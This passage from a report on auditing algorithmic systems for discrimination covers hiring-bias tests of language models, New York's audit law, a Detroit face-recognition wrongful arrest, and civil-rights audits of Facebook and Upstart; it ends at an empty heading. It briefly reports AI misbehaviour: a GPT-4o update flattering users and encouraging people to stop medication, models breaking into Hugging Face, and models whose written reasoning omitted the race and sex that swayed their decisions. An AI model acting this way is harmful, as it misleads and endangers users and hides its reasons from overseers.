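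Buolamwini sent the results to the companies before publishing them, and AI News reported that IBM replied the same day. In *Actionable Auditing*, Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the companies' systems. All three companies had released new versions within seven months, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Raji and Buolamwini also tested Amazon and Kairos, which the original audit had not named. Amazon's error rate on darker-skinned women was 31.4 percent and Kairos's was 22.5 percent.

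That comparison suggests naming companies works, but it covers only five companies, and they weren't randomly assigned to be named or left alone. IBM's Ruchir Puri said the company's new model was not specifically a response to the research, according to The Urban News' *Addressing Gender and Racial Bias in Facial Recognition Technology*. The retest also used the same 1,270 portraits, so it doesn't measure how much the products improved on other faces. Still, the companies fixed a large problem quickly and without a lawsuit.

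In *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*, Microsoft later announced that it would stop offering gender prediction to new customers in June 2022 and to existing ones a year later, citing the risk of stereotyping and discrimination as one reason. An audit of error rates could not have settled whether Microsoft should sell such a product at all.

### No single decision to count

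Buolamwini and Gebru could run their audit from outside because anyone could submit a photograph and get one of two answers. A frontier model accepts almost any request, so the same model may rank job applicants for one customer and summarize tenants' rental histories for another. Its developer usually doesn't know who got the job or the apartment.

The customer also shapes the results. An employer that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model writes the instructions, sets the cut-off and decides whether a person will check the answers. Any of these choices can create or remove a disparity. The employer also holds the applicants' records, so an auditor who examines only the developer will miss the outcomes. Examining a single employer reveals little about the others.

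Researchers work around the missing outcomes by using invented applicants. The method comes from older experiments in which economists sent employers matched résumés under different names. In a paired-prompt test, the auditor gives the model a résumé with a name common among Black Americans and asks whether to offer an interview. The auditor then submits the same résumé with a name common among white Americans. Since nothing else has changed, a consistent difference in the answers must come from the name. The auditor can also swap pronouns or colleges, or rewrite a passage from standard English into African American English. Dialect is the hardest of these to isolate because rewriting a passage can also change its tone.

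Pairing makes the test more sensitive because only the résumés on which the model's answer changes with the name affect the result. Suppose the answer changes on 100 of 1,000 résumés, favoring the Black name in 60 cases and the white name in 40. The interview rates then differ by two percentage points. If the two sets of answers came from unrelated applicants, with about half getting interviews, z would be 0.9, which is not statistically significant. For matched pairs, z is usually calculated as the difference between the two kinds of change divided by the square root of their total, which here is 20 / √100, or 2.0.

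Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, used this method to test whether earlier findings that a short instruction not to discriminate removed most bias would hold under more realistic conditions. They confirmed the findings with bare résumés, then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. In other versions, they told the model to accept only the top 10 percent of candidates. They kept the instructions against discrimination in all these versions.

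The bias came back, with gaps in interview rates of up to 12 percentage points. In one open model, Mistral Small 24B, the gap rose from 2 points to 11. GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash all showed racial gaps of 6 to 9 points when the prompt included a description of Meta's culture. Asking the models to reason before answering made the gap disappear, but it returned when Karvonen and Marks also told them to be highly selective.

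All these gaps favored Black candidates over white candidates and women over men, the reverse of what most people would expect from the history of hiring discrimination. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the diversity language in Meta's description caused the gaps, but removing it made little difference. The models also favored candidates who listed an alumni group from Howard University or Morehouse College, which are historically Black, over those who listed one from Georgetown or Emory.

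Other tests have had different results. Karvonen and Marks describe a large study by An and colleagues that found race and gender gaps of only one or two points, and other research that found bias against candidates with disabilities. Models also seem to penalize Black speakers for their dialect. In a 2024 *Nature* article cited by Bommasani and colleagues, Valentin Hofmann and colleagues found that language models made covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect. A model could favor an applicant with a Black-sounding name and penalize the same applicant for how she writes.

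An overseer therefore can't assume it knows which group a model disadvantages. Title VII protects white men too, so an organization with official powers would have to look for gaps in both directions and publish any it found. That could be awkward for a group whose members and donors expect it to fight discrimination against Black Americans. A statute could help by requiring the organization to publish its test plan before it sees any results.

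Karvonen and Marks compared only Black candidates with white ones and men with women, mostly left out detailed job descriptions, and used models that developers have since replaced. Nobody can test every combination of instructions, and a good result under one prompt is weak evidence about another. Ten occupations, ten employers, four wordings of the anti-bias instruction and two answer formats make 800 combinations, and a perfectly fair model would fail about 40 of them by chance at the usual 5 percent threshold.

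An overseer could read every explanation a hiring tool produces and still miss its bias. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when they changed the candidate's apparent race or sex. Neither trait appeared in the model's written reasoning for any of them.

Access to the inside of the model is more useful. A language model represents what it reads as long lists of numbers, called activations. Karvonen and Marks averaged these for text about Black people and for text about white people, and the difference between the averages gave them a direction associated with race. They did the same for sex. Whenever the model read a résumé, they moved its activations to the midpoint along each direction:

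v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

Here v is the original activation, u is the direction (scaled to length one), v·u measures how far v lies along u, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. After the change, the model can no longer use that direction to tell the groups apart. In the four open models tested, this usually cut the gap to less than one percentage point and always to less than 2.5. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by 0.1 to 3.7 points.

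This kind of edit looks a lot like a less discriminatory alternative, although a general knowledge test doesn't measure how well a model picks employees. Anyone can download an open model and edit it this way, but outsiders can't do the same to Claude unless Anthropic gives them access.

Another reason to audit the developer as well as its customers is that employers who use the same vendor may reject the same people. Bommasani and colleagues found that 4 percent of people who applied to ten positions through pymetrics were rejected from all ten. If the decisions had been independent, with the average rejection rate of about 42 percent, the figure would have been roughly 0.02 percent. They also examined an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large firms, which did not all rely on one vendor. In that experiment, applicants were rejected everywhere they applied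 about as often as independent decisions would predict.

An employer that checks its own tool will not notice this pattern, because it sees only its own applicants. The pymetrics models were not language models, so the result may not apply to them. But if thousands of employers build their tools on the same few frontier models, they could plausibly keep rejecting the same people, even if those people do not share a race or sex.

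### What happened when New York City required audits

New York City has run the longest trial of compulsory audits. Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools to screen people for jobs or promotions. Each year they must have an independent auditor calculate the tool's impact ratios by race and sex. They must also publish a summary and tell candidates about the tool. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and still comply. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the rules also let the auditor decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

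A few months after the law took effect, 155 Cornell students searched the websites of 391 employers, spending up to half an hour on each. *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024) reports that they found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. The other employers may not have broken the law, because it covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other evidence, and each employer decides for itself whether it meets one of those conditions. Of 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues use the term "null compliance" for this situation, in which nobody outside the company can tell a violation from an exemption.

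The audits that employers published looked surprisingly good, with only nine of 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But in a companion study, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that threshold. Several said that clients had paid for an audit and then chose not to post it. Consumer Reports' *New Research*, which describes the study, reports that these clients probably withheld their audits because a bad one is useful evidence for anyone who wants to sue. The city's penalty is at most $1,500 a day for each violation, and a discrimination suit can cost far more.

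Gerchick and colleagues later gathered every audit they could find up to November 2024. Of these 116 audits, 53 percent contained at least one ratio below 0.8. A single audit can report dozens of ratios and needs only one below 0.8 to count, so this is less of a contradiction than it seems.

The quality of the audits was a bigger problem. In 83 percent of them, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. In the audits that reported how many applicants had missing data, 70 percent of the impact ratios could have been below 0.8 if all those applicants came from one group. On the milder assumption that they resembled the other applicants, the figure was 28 percent. Some auditors had used invented data, and at least one had generated applicants' scores with a random-number function. The law also lets an auditor combine records from several employers, and this kind of pooling hid the disparities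 at pymetrics.

Enforcement was weak too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, published a review of the city department that enforces the law. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the department had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems at the same companies. The department had also not consulted the city's technology office when it judged possible violations.

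*NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, gives the fullest account of the review. Both work for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and produced a fifth of the reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected, so they have an interest in stricter enforcement. They report that the department accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It said that its resources were limited and that it saw no evidence of widespread violations. It refused to set up a process for finding violations before anyone complained, and it would not commit to fully investigating those the Comptroller had already found.

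The 32 companies came from lists that Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) had published. Outsiders with no official powers had therefore done much of the department's searching, which is decent evidence that a third party can make a regulator more effective. But when the department declined to follow up, the outsiders had no way to take the matter further. Local Law 144 does not let job seekers sue, and it gives groups like the ACLU no role in the department's dealings with employers.

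### Who does the auditing, and which laws still support it

Advocacy groups have done little of this work. University researchers led the studies of pymetrics and of the 391 employers, and Consumer Reports helped contact the companies. Karvonen was an independent researcher and Marks worked at Anthropic, so an employee of a frontier developer helped produce some of the most unfavorable evidence about its model. Specialist firms such as Holistic AI, DCI Consulting and BABL AI conduct the audits that New York requires, and the companies they audit pay them.

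The law firm DLA Piper suggests that employers have outside lawyers review their existing bias audits under legal privilege, which generally means they don't have to give the review to the other side in a lawsuit. This is sensible advice for employers, but it doesn't help job applicants.

The main exceptions among advocates are the ACLU, whose staff wrote *Auditing the Audits* with university colleagues, and Buolamwini of the Algorithmic Justice League. Both show that an advocacy organization can do careful technical work or attract people who can. Most of the others would probably have to hire statisticians or commission the tests, as happened when civil-rights groups took part in reviews of Airbnb and the lender Upstart. Public funding could cover this ordinary expense. Neither step would prepare the organizations to test whether a model can help someone build a weapon, which takes different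 methods and experts.

The law behind these audits has become less certain. In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, which told federal agencies to give disparate-impact cases low priority. Bommasani and colleagues considered the order's eventual effect on employment policy unclear. Private plaintiffs can still bring disparate-impact claims under Title VII, which an executive order cannot repeal. But they now have less reason to expect help from the EEOC, which can investigate and demand company records that ordinary applicants never see.

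Some states are moving the other way. Since January 2026, it has been a civil-rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, according to Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). Illinois also bans using zip codes as a stand-in for race or another protected trait, though by June the state had postponed its detailed rules on notifying workers. Under a Connecticut law that takes effect in October 2027, using an automated tool is no defense to a discrimination claim. The law does not require audits, but courts may consider an employer's bias testing when they judge a claim. That could give employers a reason to test their tools and show the results, which New York's law largely failed to do.

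## How affected communities find and contest harms

An auditor needs a reason to examine one system rather than another, and that reason often comes from someone the system has already hurt. Civil-rights organizations think they have an advantage here. According to *Snapshot*, a 2024 briefing from the Leadership Conference's Center for Civil Rights and Technology, "those who are closest to the problems are also closest to the solutions."

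Usually, a person who has been harmed reports it to an organization, which compares the report with others to look for a pattern. Someone then tests the system or obtains its records to find out whether the pattern is real. The organization demands a remedy, and the people affected decide whether what they get is good enough.

The process can fail at any point. An injured person who doesn't know that software was involved has nothing to report. The organization needs comparable reports in one place, or it can't tell a pattern from bad luck. Testers need access to the system or its records. A company can ignore a demand that isn't backed by a lawsuit or bad publicity. People can't judge a remedy unless somebody keeps publishing figures after the settlement.

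### Robert Williams and the Detroit police

In 2018 a shoplifter took several watches from a Shinola store in Detroit. Police sent a blurry still from the store's video to the Michigan State Police, whose face recognition search returned an expired driver's license photo of Robert Williams, a Black man from Farmington Hills. Detroit police put his photo in a lineup and showed it to a security contractor, who had not been at the store and had only watched the same video. The contractor picked Williams. In January 2020 officers arrested him outside his home, in front of his wife and two young daughters, and held him for thirty hours, according to the ACLU's *Williams v. City of Detroit*.

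Williams could complain about the software because officers admitted that the computer had got it wrong. Others may never learn of such an error. His lawyer Philip Mayor told Insurance Journal (2024) that people arrested after a scan and a lineup often face heavy pressure to plead guilty, especially if they have a criminal record. People who plead guilty under that pressure are unlikely to appear in a count of wrongful arrests.

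In June 2020 the ACLU of Michigan filed a complaint for Williams, demanding that Detroit police stop using face recognition in investigations, delete his photos from their databases and expunge his mugshot (Common Dreams, 2020). He sued in April 2021, represented by the ACLU and a University of Michigan law clinic. By 2023 six people in the country had reported false accusations based on face recognition. All six were Black, and three of the cases were in Detroit. Six cases are far too few for the statistics an auditor would want, but three from one police department suggested a problem with its procedures.

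The lawyers investigated the police procedures through discovery, in which each side in a lawsuit must hand over documents and answer questions under oath. They obtained police memos and questioned city officials. The ACLU says this made it obvious that Detroit had no face recognition policy when police ran the search. An audit of the software's error rate would have missed the lack of a policy, the weak lineup, and the facts the detective left out of his warrant application.

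Detroit adopted a face recognition policy in September 2019 that warned that a match was not a positive identification. In February 2023, police still arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking. The victim had picked her from a photo lineup after a face recognition search. The software looks for people who resemble the suspect, so a witness who picks the same person may just be noticing the same resemblance, even though the choice seems to confirm the match.

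The settlement dealt with this problem directly. Detroit agreed in June 2024 to pay Williams $300,000, without admitting liability, and to follow new rules set out in the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal With Prejudice* (2024):

- police may not arrest someone, or ask for a warrant, because of a match and a lineup alone;
- before a photo lineup, a supervisor must confirm that other reliable evidence points to the suspect;
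- the officer showing the photos must not know which one is the suspect;
- if a case leads to charges, prosecutors must receive the search reports, including anything about the image that made the match less reliable.

The city may not weaken these protections for four years, and it must send the ACLU of Michigan any changes it proposes. Until June 2028, either side can ask the court to enforce the agreement. Williams and his lawyers temporarily have something close to the powers that Ayres and Braithwaite wanted for a third party, but they had to sue to get them.

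Searches have since become rare. The Detroit Police Department's *Facial Recognition & License Plate Readers* (2025) shows 102 searches in 2023 and 27 in 2024, and BridgeDetroit reported nine in 2025, only one of which produced a lead. The department credits the new rules, which it put into practice in August 2024. They probably aren't the whole explanation, because searches had already slowed by then. At the 2023 pace, the department would have reached 27 by early April. The lawsuits had presumably made the police more careful, and the department had revised its search forms in December 2023.

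By their own standard, Williams and the ACLU won only part of what they had asked for. Insurance Journal's *Detroit to Pay $300K to Man Wrongfully Accused of Shoplifting* (2024) reported that Williams welcomed the safeguards but said he would rather the police didn't use the technology at all. One of the ACLU's lawyers told BridgeDetroit that the right number of searches was zero.

Outsiders also have trouble checking compliance with the settlement's other terms. The settlement required the police to review every arrest that followed a face recognition lead between 2017 and August 2023, and to tell prosecutors about any that lacked independent evidence. The department told BridgeDetroit that it had finished the audit but did not immediately provide a summary. It also said it had no data on how often face recognition had led to an arrest, although the audit should have produced a list of such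 arrests. When BridgeDetroit asked the state police how many searches they had run for Detroit, they quoted $1,000 for the records.

The settlement guaranteed nothing for other victims. In August 2025 a federal judge called Woodruff's arrest troubling but dismissed her lawsuit because her lawyer had not shown that the officer lacked probable cause, according to Gander Newsroom's *Woman wrongly accused of carjacking loses lawsuit against Detroit police* (2025). Her lawyer planned to appeal. The ACLU now counts at least 14 publicly known wrongful arrests nationwide. The company that sold Detroit its software was not a defendant in Williams's case, so the settlement changed how one customer used face recognition but did not change the product.

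### The welfare recipients who opposed Smart Check

Amsterdam consulted the people its system would affect before using it. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to select welfare applications for investigation. Investigators can demand bank records and visit homes unannounced, and more than half of their investigations of applications found nothing wrong. City officials hoped the model would flag fewer people than caseworkers did, and choose them more fairly. The model scored each applicant on 15 characteristics, such as assets and previous benefits, using patterns from about 3,400 past investigations.

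The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the newspaper Trouw, reports that officials presented the plan in the fall of 2021 to the Participation Council, a 15-member committee of benefits recipients, advocates and others. Its members had good reason to be wary, because the national government had resigned that year over a scandal in which officials using an algorithm wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of child-care benefit fraud.

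After the council objected, the city used fewer variables and dropped some that could introduce bias, such as age. But in March 2022 the council wrote that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and should end. It argued that scoring everyone was disproportionate because only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent. The city continued the experiment without the council's support.

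The first bias test of Amsterdam's welfare fraud algorithm, in May 2022, went badly. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the results for Dutch and non-Dutch applicants on four measures.

| | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
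| Share of applicants with sound applications who were flagged | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Share of flagged applicants who were wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model was harder on non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and harder on Dutch applicants on the last. When two groups differ in how often their applications really need investigating, a model generally can't treat them equally on all of these measures at once. City officials chose the second measure because they wanted to spread the burden of pointless investigations evenly. Their choice was defensible, but it was a judgment about what welfare applicants are owed, and the council existed to discuss that kind of question.

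The city then changed how much weight the model gave to past cases from Western and non-Western nationals, and the gap between the two groups almost disappeared. But when the city tried the corrected model on nearly 1,600 new applications in the summer of 2023, the bias reversed. The model was 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals than non-Dutch applicants. It also flagged more people than the old process and was hardly better at finding applications worth investigating. One likely reason is that more than half of its training cases had deserved investigation, while caseworkers flagged only about 7 percent of people.

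In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot. He later said he would have found it very hard to justify continuing with a biased algorithm. Smart Check had cost roughly €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm Deloitte, which had approved it.

The council had asked the city to stop 20 months earlier, partly because of the risk of discrimination. It could not force the city to stop, and the city seems to have done so because of its own tests. If the pilot had shown no bias, Groot Wassink would have lost his stated reason for stopping, but the council would still have thought it wrong to score every applicant to catch 3 percent of them.

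There is a reasonable case against giving such a council a veto. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, doubted that its members would ever have accepted Smart Check. When the city dropped the model, it went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city has several times postponed a promised report on their biases. Stopping the software did nothing to fix the old process, which the council had always called discriminatory, according to Anke van der Vliet, a longtime member.

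### Participation-washing

*Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning* (Sloane, Moss and colleagues, 2020) warned of "participation-washing", in which organizations use community involvement to make an exploitative project look fair. Sloane and colleagues noted that people already do a great deal of unpaid and unacknowledged work for AI, such as labeling images to prove to a website that they are human. Companies also run short consultations and then ignore the answers. Sloane and colleagues contrasted these practices with long-term partnerships, in which the people affected help to shape the system, but doubted that companies could do this well.

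Some employees at the companies share this worry. One, interviewed for *Going public* (2023), a study of commercial AI labs, said participation could be reduced to "Oh, yeah, we talked to some Black people."

Amsterdam's consultation was better than that because it changed the model. But a less scrupulous city could have cited the same three meetings as proof of community support and left out the letter. Three conditions would make this harder.

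Paying people who contribute is the simplest change. Sloane and colleagues wanted companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and compensate those who contribute. But a developer that pays its critics directly gains influence over them, which people already worry about with corporate donors. A public fund or a levy on all developers would be safer.

Timing also matters. The Participation Council first saw Smart Check about two years after design work began, when officials already had a plan to defend. Amsterdam's elected city council learned of the project even later, in the month the pilot was due to start.

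The hardest condition to meet is giving participants power. Sherry Arnstein's older "Ladder of Citizen Participation", summarized in *Participation in the age of foundation models* (2024), ranks participation by how much power citizens actually gain. The Participation Council could advise but could not stop a project. De Koning's supporters could fairly argue that an absolute veto might protect a bad existing system. A right to suspend a project until a regulator or court has heard the objection would avoid most of that problem and require officials to answer the council's letter before going ahead.

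### Finding a pattern among hundreds of millions of users

Detroit had one police department, about a hundred searches a year and victims whose names were known. A frontier developer may have hundreds of millions of users. If a chatbot with 500 million users gives one in a million of them dangerous medical advice in a particular week, 500 people receive it. If one in a hundred of those people complains, there will be five complaints, probably from different countries and mixed in with thousands about other things.

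Even a large pile of complaints can mislead. The number of reports depends on three things:

reports = people exposed × share harmed × share of those harmed who report it

A group that suffers half as much harm as another can still file twice as many reports. If a model harms 2 percent of a group of 10,000 users and 5 percent of those harmed report it, the group files 10 reports. If it harms 1 percent of a second group of the same size and 20 percent of those harmed report it, that group files 20. Strolovitch's findings about whose problems get attention suggest that this could easily happen. An outside organization usually sees only the reports, and it needs the developer's usage data to work out how many people in each group were harmed.

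*Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2025) proposes a system for collecting reports about a particular AI product, analyzing them together and deciding in advance what result would trigger action. The proposal is modeled on the American database of suspected vaccine side effects. After doctors noticed heart inflammation following COVID-19 vaccination, researchers used reports in that database to show that the added risk was concentrated in younger men. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, by contrast, sends each complaint to the bank concerned, which has to respond. That can help the person who complained, but outside academics had to look for patterns across complaints.

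Dai and colleagues note that public AI incident databases mostly collect news stories about many different systems, so they provide little information about how often any one model fails.

Users can sometimes get a harm fixed without a formal reporting system. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and its answers began to flatter users, endorse conspiracy theories and encourage people to stop taking their medication. People posted examples on Twitter, and OpenAI withdrew the update after about a week. But this problem affected many users and made for funny posts. Around the same time, people on Reddit described relatives whose delusions had grown over weeks of conversation with ChatGPT. Those accounts reached national magazines but did not lead to a comparably quick fix. Dai and colleagues suggest this was partly because a rollback could not solve the problem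 and because individual stories were easier to treat as isolated.

A civil-rights organization could collect such reports, and people who distrust OpenAI might be more willing to talk to it. It could also bring press attention or a lawsuit. But it would know little beyond what people send in, and its funding could be insecure, since foundations fund many of these projects and may stop. Mozilla's volunteers gathered evidence that YouTube was recommending videos they regretted watching, some of which broke YouTube's own rules. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed its algorithm as a result. FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers, had more success and contributed to legislation.

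Harms are also harder to contest when a frontier model is built into another company's product. A tenant rejected by screening software deals with her landlord, who bought it from a vendor, who may have built it on a frontier model. She is unlikely to know which model. Her complaint would have to pass through both the landlord and the vendor to reach the developer, and both have reasons to keep quiet. Detroit's remedy, changing how the customer uses the software, would be enough if the landlord had set the cut-off score badly. If the fault lies in the model, every other landlord using it may have the same problem, and only the developer can fix it for all of them. An overseer would therefore need the power to find out which model a product uses, as well as somewhere to send the complaint.

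Outside flaw disclosure is another way to find and contest harms, and it can start with a tester rather than a victim. Software companies have long accepted reports of security holes from outsiders and sometimes pay for them through bug bounties. The Algorithmic Justice League published a study in 2022 on adapting bounties to algorithmic harms. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre et al., 2025) covers disclosure for general-purpose models. According to Dai and colleagues, it reviews existing methods and the related law and sets out a sample procedure for reporting a flaw.

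A useful report has to identify the model version and include enough of the conversation for someone else to reproduce the problem. The tester also needs assurance that the developer won't close her account or sue her for probing its model. If the same request causes problems in several companies' models, someone has to tell each company. Dai and colleagues add that fixing flaws one report at a time can miss a pattern, so disclosure works best alongside a system that analyzes reports together.

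### Harms with no earlier victims

In Cursor's *Fairness methods alone won't fix algorithmic discrimination*, the researcher Hilde Weerts says that discrimination can only really be established after it has happened. That is a serious problem for the first people harmed, but their complaints can protect others, as Williams's did. A process that begins with an injury cannot by itself prevent a first catastrophe. An engineered virus that has been spreading for a week, for example, cannot be withdrawn the way OpenAI could withdraw a flattering chatbot after a week of complaints.

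Amsterdam's Participation Council objected to Smart Check before the system had scored any real applicants. The council could foresee the harm because its members had seen similar ones. Van der Vliet had been campaigning for welfare recipients since the 1970s, and the child-care scandal was fresh in everyone's mind. No community has comparable experience with an AI-assisted pandemic.

Flaw disclosure avoids part of this problem, since a tester can report that a model gives dangerous instructions before anyone follows them. The tester would need to know enough biology to recognize that the instructions would work, though. Near misses can also give warning, as when OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face. But most of the evidence is in the logs of the developer and the company attacked, and a community organization would see it only if one of them chose to report it or the law required them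 to.

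## What civil-rights reviewers achieved inside companies and on a government board

A company can let outsiders see its records without a lawsuit or a new law. Civil-rights reviewers have worked this way with Facebook, the online lending company Upstart and the rental platform Airbnb. In 2024 civil-rights leaders also sat on a federal board with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. None of the company reviews examined a frontier model, but they are the closest precedent for civil-rights oversight of frontier developers. The main things to compare are who appointed the reviewers, what data they saw, what they could compel, what changed and how long the changes lasted.

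### Facebook's civil rights audit

Civil-rights organizations and some members of Congress pressed Facebook to accept an audit, but Facebook hired the auditor. In May 2018 it chose Laura Murphy, a former ACLU executive (Ortutay, 2020, *Facebook civil rights audit finds 'serious setbacks' marred progress*). Murphy worked with Megan Cacace, a partner at the civil-rights law firm Relman Colfax, and collected concerns from more than 100 organizations. At first Facebook did not promise to publish anything and its top managers were not much involved, but pressure from advocates changed both. The audit produced three public reports, the last of which was *Facebook's Civil Rights Audit* (Murphy and Cacace, 2020).

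The auditors, Murphy and Cacace, had plenty of contact with Facebook's staff but less access to its data. Three employees supported them full-time and more than 15 others part-time. But when Facebook reported removing 4.7 million pieces of content connected to organized hate in early 2020, the auditors could not judge what the figure meant because they did not know how much remained. They also never got the full details of Facebook's pilot projects on fairness in AI, including Fairness Flow, an optional tool that checks whether a model is less accurate for some groups than for others. They could not say whether any of the pilots worked, partly because the pilots were so new.

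The auditors could recommend changes but could not require any. Facebook often accepted a modest version of what they asked for.

| Subject | What Facebook had agreed to by July 2020 | What the auditors still wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Leadership | Hire a vice president for civil rights | Give that person a team from the start |
| New products | Add civil-rights questions to some reviews, nearly all of them voluntary | Make reviews mandatory and able to stop a launch |
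| White nationalism | Ban posts that support it by name | Ban posts that support the same ideas in other words |
| Voting | Widen the rules against voter suppression | Apply them to President Trump's posts |
| AI | Try out fairness tools on some models | Require testing of all models |

The dispute over Trump's posts was the most serious. The auditors thought his May 2020 posts about mail-in voting in Michigan, Nevada and California broke Facebook's own rules, as did another post that they considered hateful and violent. They objected strongly, but Facebook left the posts up, and some civil-rights groups organized an advertising boycott. Facebook's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, announced new voting policies in June but did not reverse the decisions. Sheryl Sandberg, then the chief operating officer, conceded in the headline of her response that the company had "a Long Way to Go" (Sandberg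 2020, *Making Progress on Civil Rights*).

Facebook's advertising system changed much more. In March 2019 the company settled discrimination lawsuits by the National Fair Housing Alliance, the Communications Workers of America, the ACLU and others. By December, people advertising housing, jobs or credit could no longer choose their audience by age, gender or zip code. The plaintiffs also won the right to test the platform themselves. Murphy and Cacace list the settlement among the changes Facebook made during the audit, but the advertising changes probably resulted mostly from the lawsuits.

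The settlement dealt mainly with advertisers' choices and much less with how Facebook's algorithms decided who saw an ad. In December 2019, researchers at Northeastern University and Upturn, a nonprofit research group, found signs that a tool for building audiences could still produce biased results. The Justice Department sued Facebook's parent company, Meta, in June 2022. Meta settled by agreeing to retire the tool and narrow the differences between the people eligible to see a housing ad and those who saw it. A court was to supervise that agreement until June 2026.

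Some of the voluntary commitments were less durable. In 2020 Facebook promised to have 30 percent more people of color in leadership positions within five years and to spend at least $100 million a year with Black-owned suppliers. In January 2025 Meta told employees that it was ending its supplier-diversity program and had already dropped its representation goals. That month it also loosened its rules on hateful speech and announced the end of its American fact-checking program, though the advertising restrictions stayed in place.

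### The Upstart monitorship

Upstart uses a machine-learning model to help banks decide who gets a loan and at what interest rate. In 2021 its partner banks made 1.3 million loans worth $11.8 billion, according to the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). The model's inputs included where applicants had gone to college. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, claimed that this made loans more expensive for people who had attended historically Black or Hispanic-serving colleges. Upstart disputed the claim. Several Democratic senators wrote to the company, and in July the center and the Legal Defense Fund sent it a letter about potential discrimination.

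That December, Upstart and the two groups signed a contract that made Relman Colfax the independent monitor of the model. In the NAACP Legal Defense Fund's *Auditing Agreement* (2020), Upstart agreed to pay the monitor up to $1.75 million, whatever it concluded, and to give it the data it needed. Upstart also had to adopt the monitor's recommendations for as long as the agreement lasted. All three parties could comment on drafts, but the monitor had the final say. The work was not legally privileged, unlike the private reviews that DLA Piper suggests to employers.

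In return, the groups promised not to sue Upstart under federal lending and housing discrimination law while the agreement lasted. They also promised not to disparage the CFPB's "no-action letter", which protected Upstart from fair-lending charges over its algorithm. They accepted that the public would never see exactly how Upstart had performed on any test. If Upstart refused a recommendation, the groups could withdraw from the agreement and sue for discrimination, but they could not ask a court to make Upstart keep its promise.

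#### Testing a model in use

The monitor first needed to know applicants' race, which lenders outside the mortgage business usually do not record, so it used Upstart's estimates based on surnames and addresses. If an applicant's surname and address suggested a 50 percent chance that she was Black and a 50 percent chance that she was white, the monitor counted her as half an applicant in each group.

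Relman Colfax's second report describes how the monitor then followed applicants through Upstart's system. The model predicts how likely each person is to default or to repay early. Upstart turns those predictions into an interest rate and then approves or rejects the application. The monitor used the same loan amount and term for everyone so that differences in what people requested would not affect the results.

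The monitor searched for a fairer model whenever a group's approval rate fell below 90 percent of the comparison group's, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. The approval rate for Black applicants was below that threshold in early 2021 and again in early 2022. The exact ratio was confidential under the contract. No other tested group fell below the threshold. Differences in interest rates were too small to count under the monitor's rules, and the monitor found no evidence that any single input acted as a stand-in for race.

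To find alternatives to Upstart's model, the monitor's technical team tried many combinations of variables and training settings, then measured the approval ratios and prediction error of each resulting model. Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022) focuses on two of these models. The table compares each with the model Upstart was using.

| | Model 2 | Model 4 |
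|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratios | Better for Black and Hispanic applicants | At least 90% for every group tested |
| Loan offers that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit of lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart earns a fee on each accepted loan, so either model would have directly increased its revenue. Its partners would have absorbed the lost profit and might eventually have taken their money elsewhere. These estimates assume that the existing model predicted everyone's behavior perfectly, which Relman Colfax knew was false.

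The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2. The existing model's average error was uncertain by about 10 points either way, and Model 2 fell within that range. A separate experiment suggested that differences of this size might not matter much in practice. In it, a fairer model was 8.9 points worse than a comparison model on loans from the period used to build them, but only 0.4 points worse on loans from early 2019. This evidence is limited because the team had used some later loans to design the fairer model and had no repayment records for people Upstart had turned down.

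Upstart replaced its model before the monitor finished this analysis, so there was no point in recommending Model 2. The monitor instead asked Upstart to run the same kind of search on each new version.

#### The disagreement over accuracy

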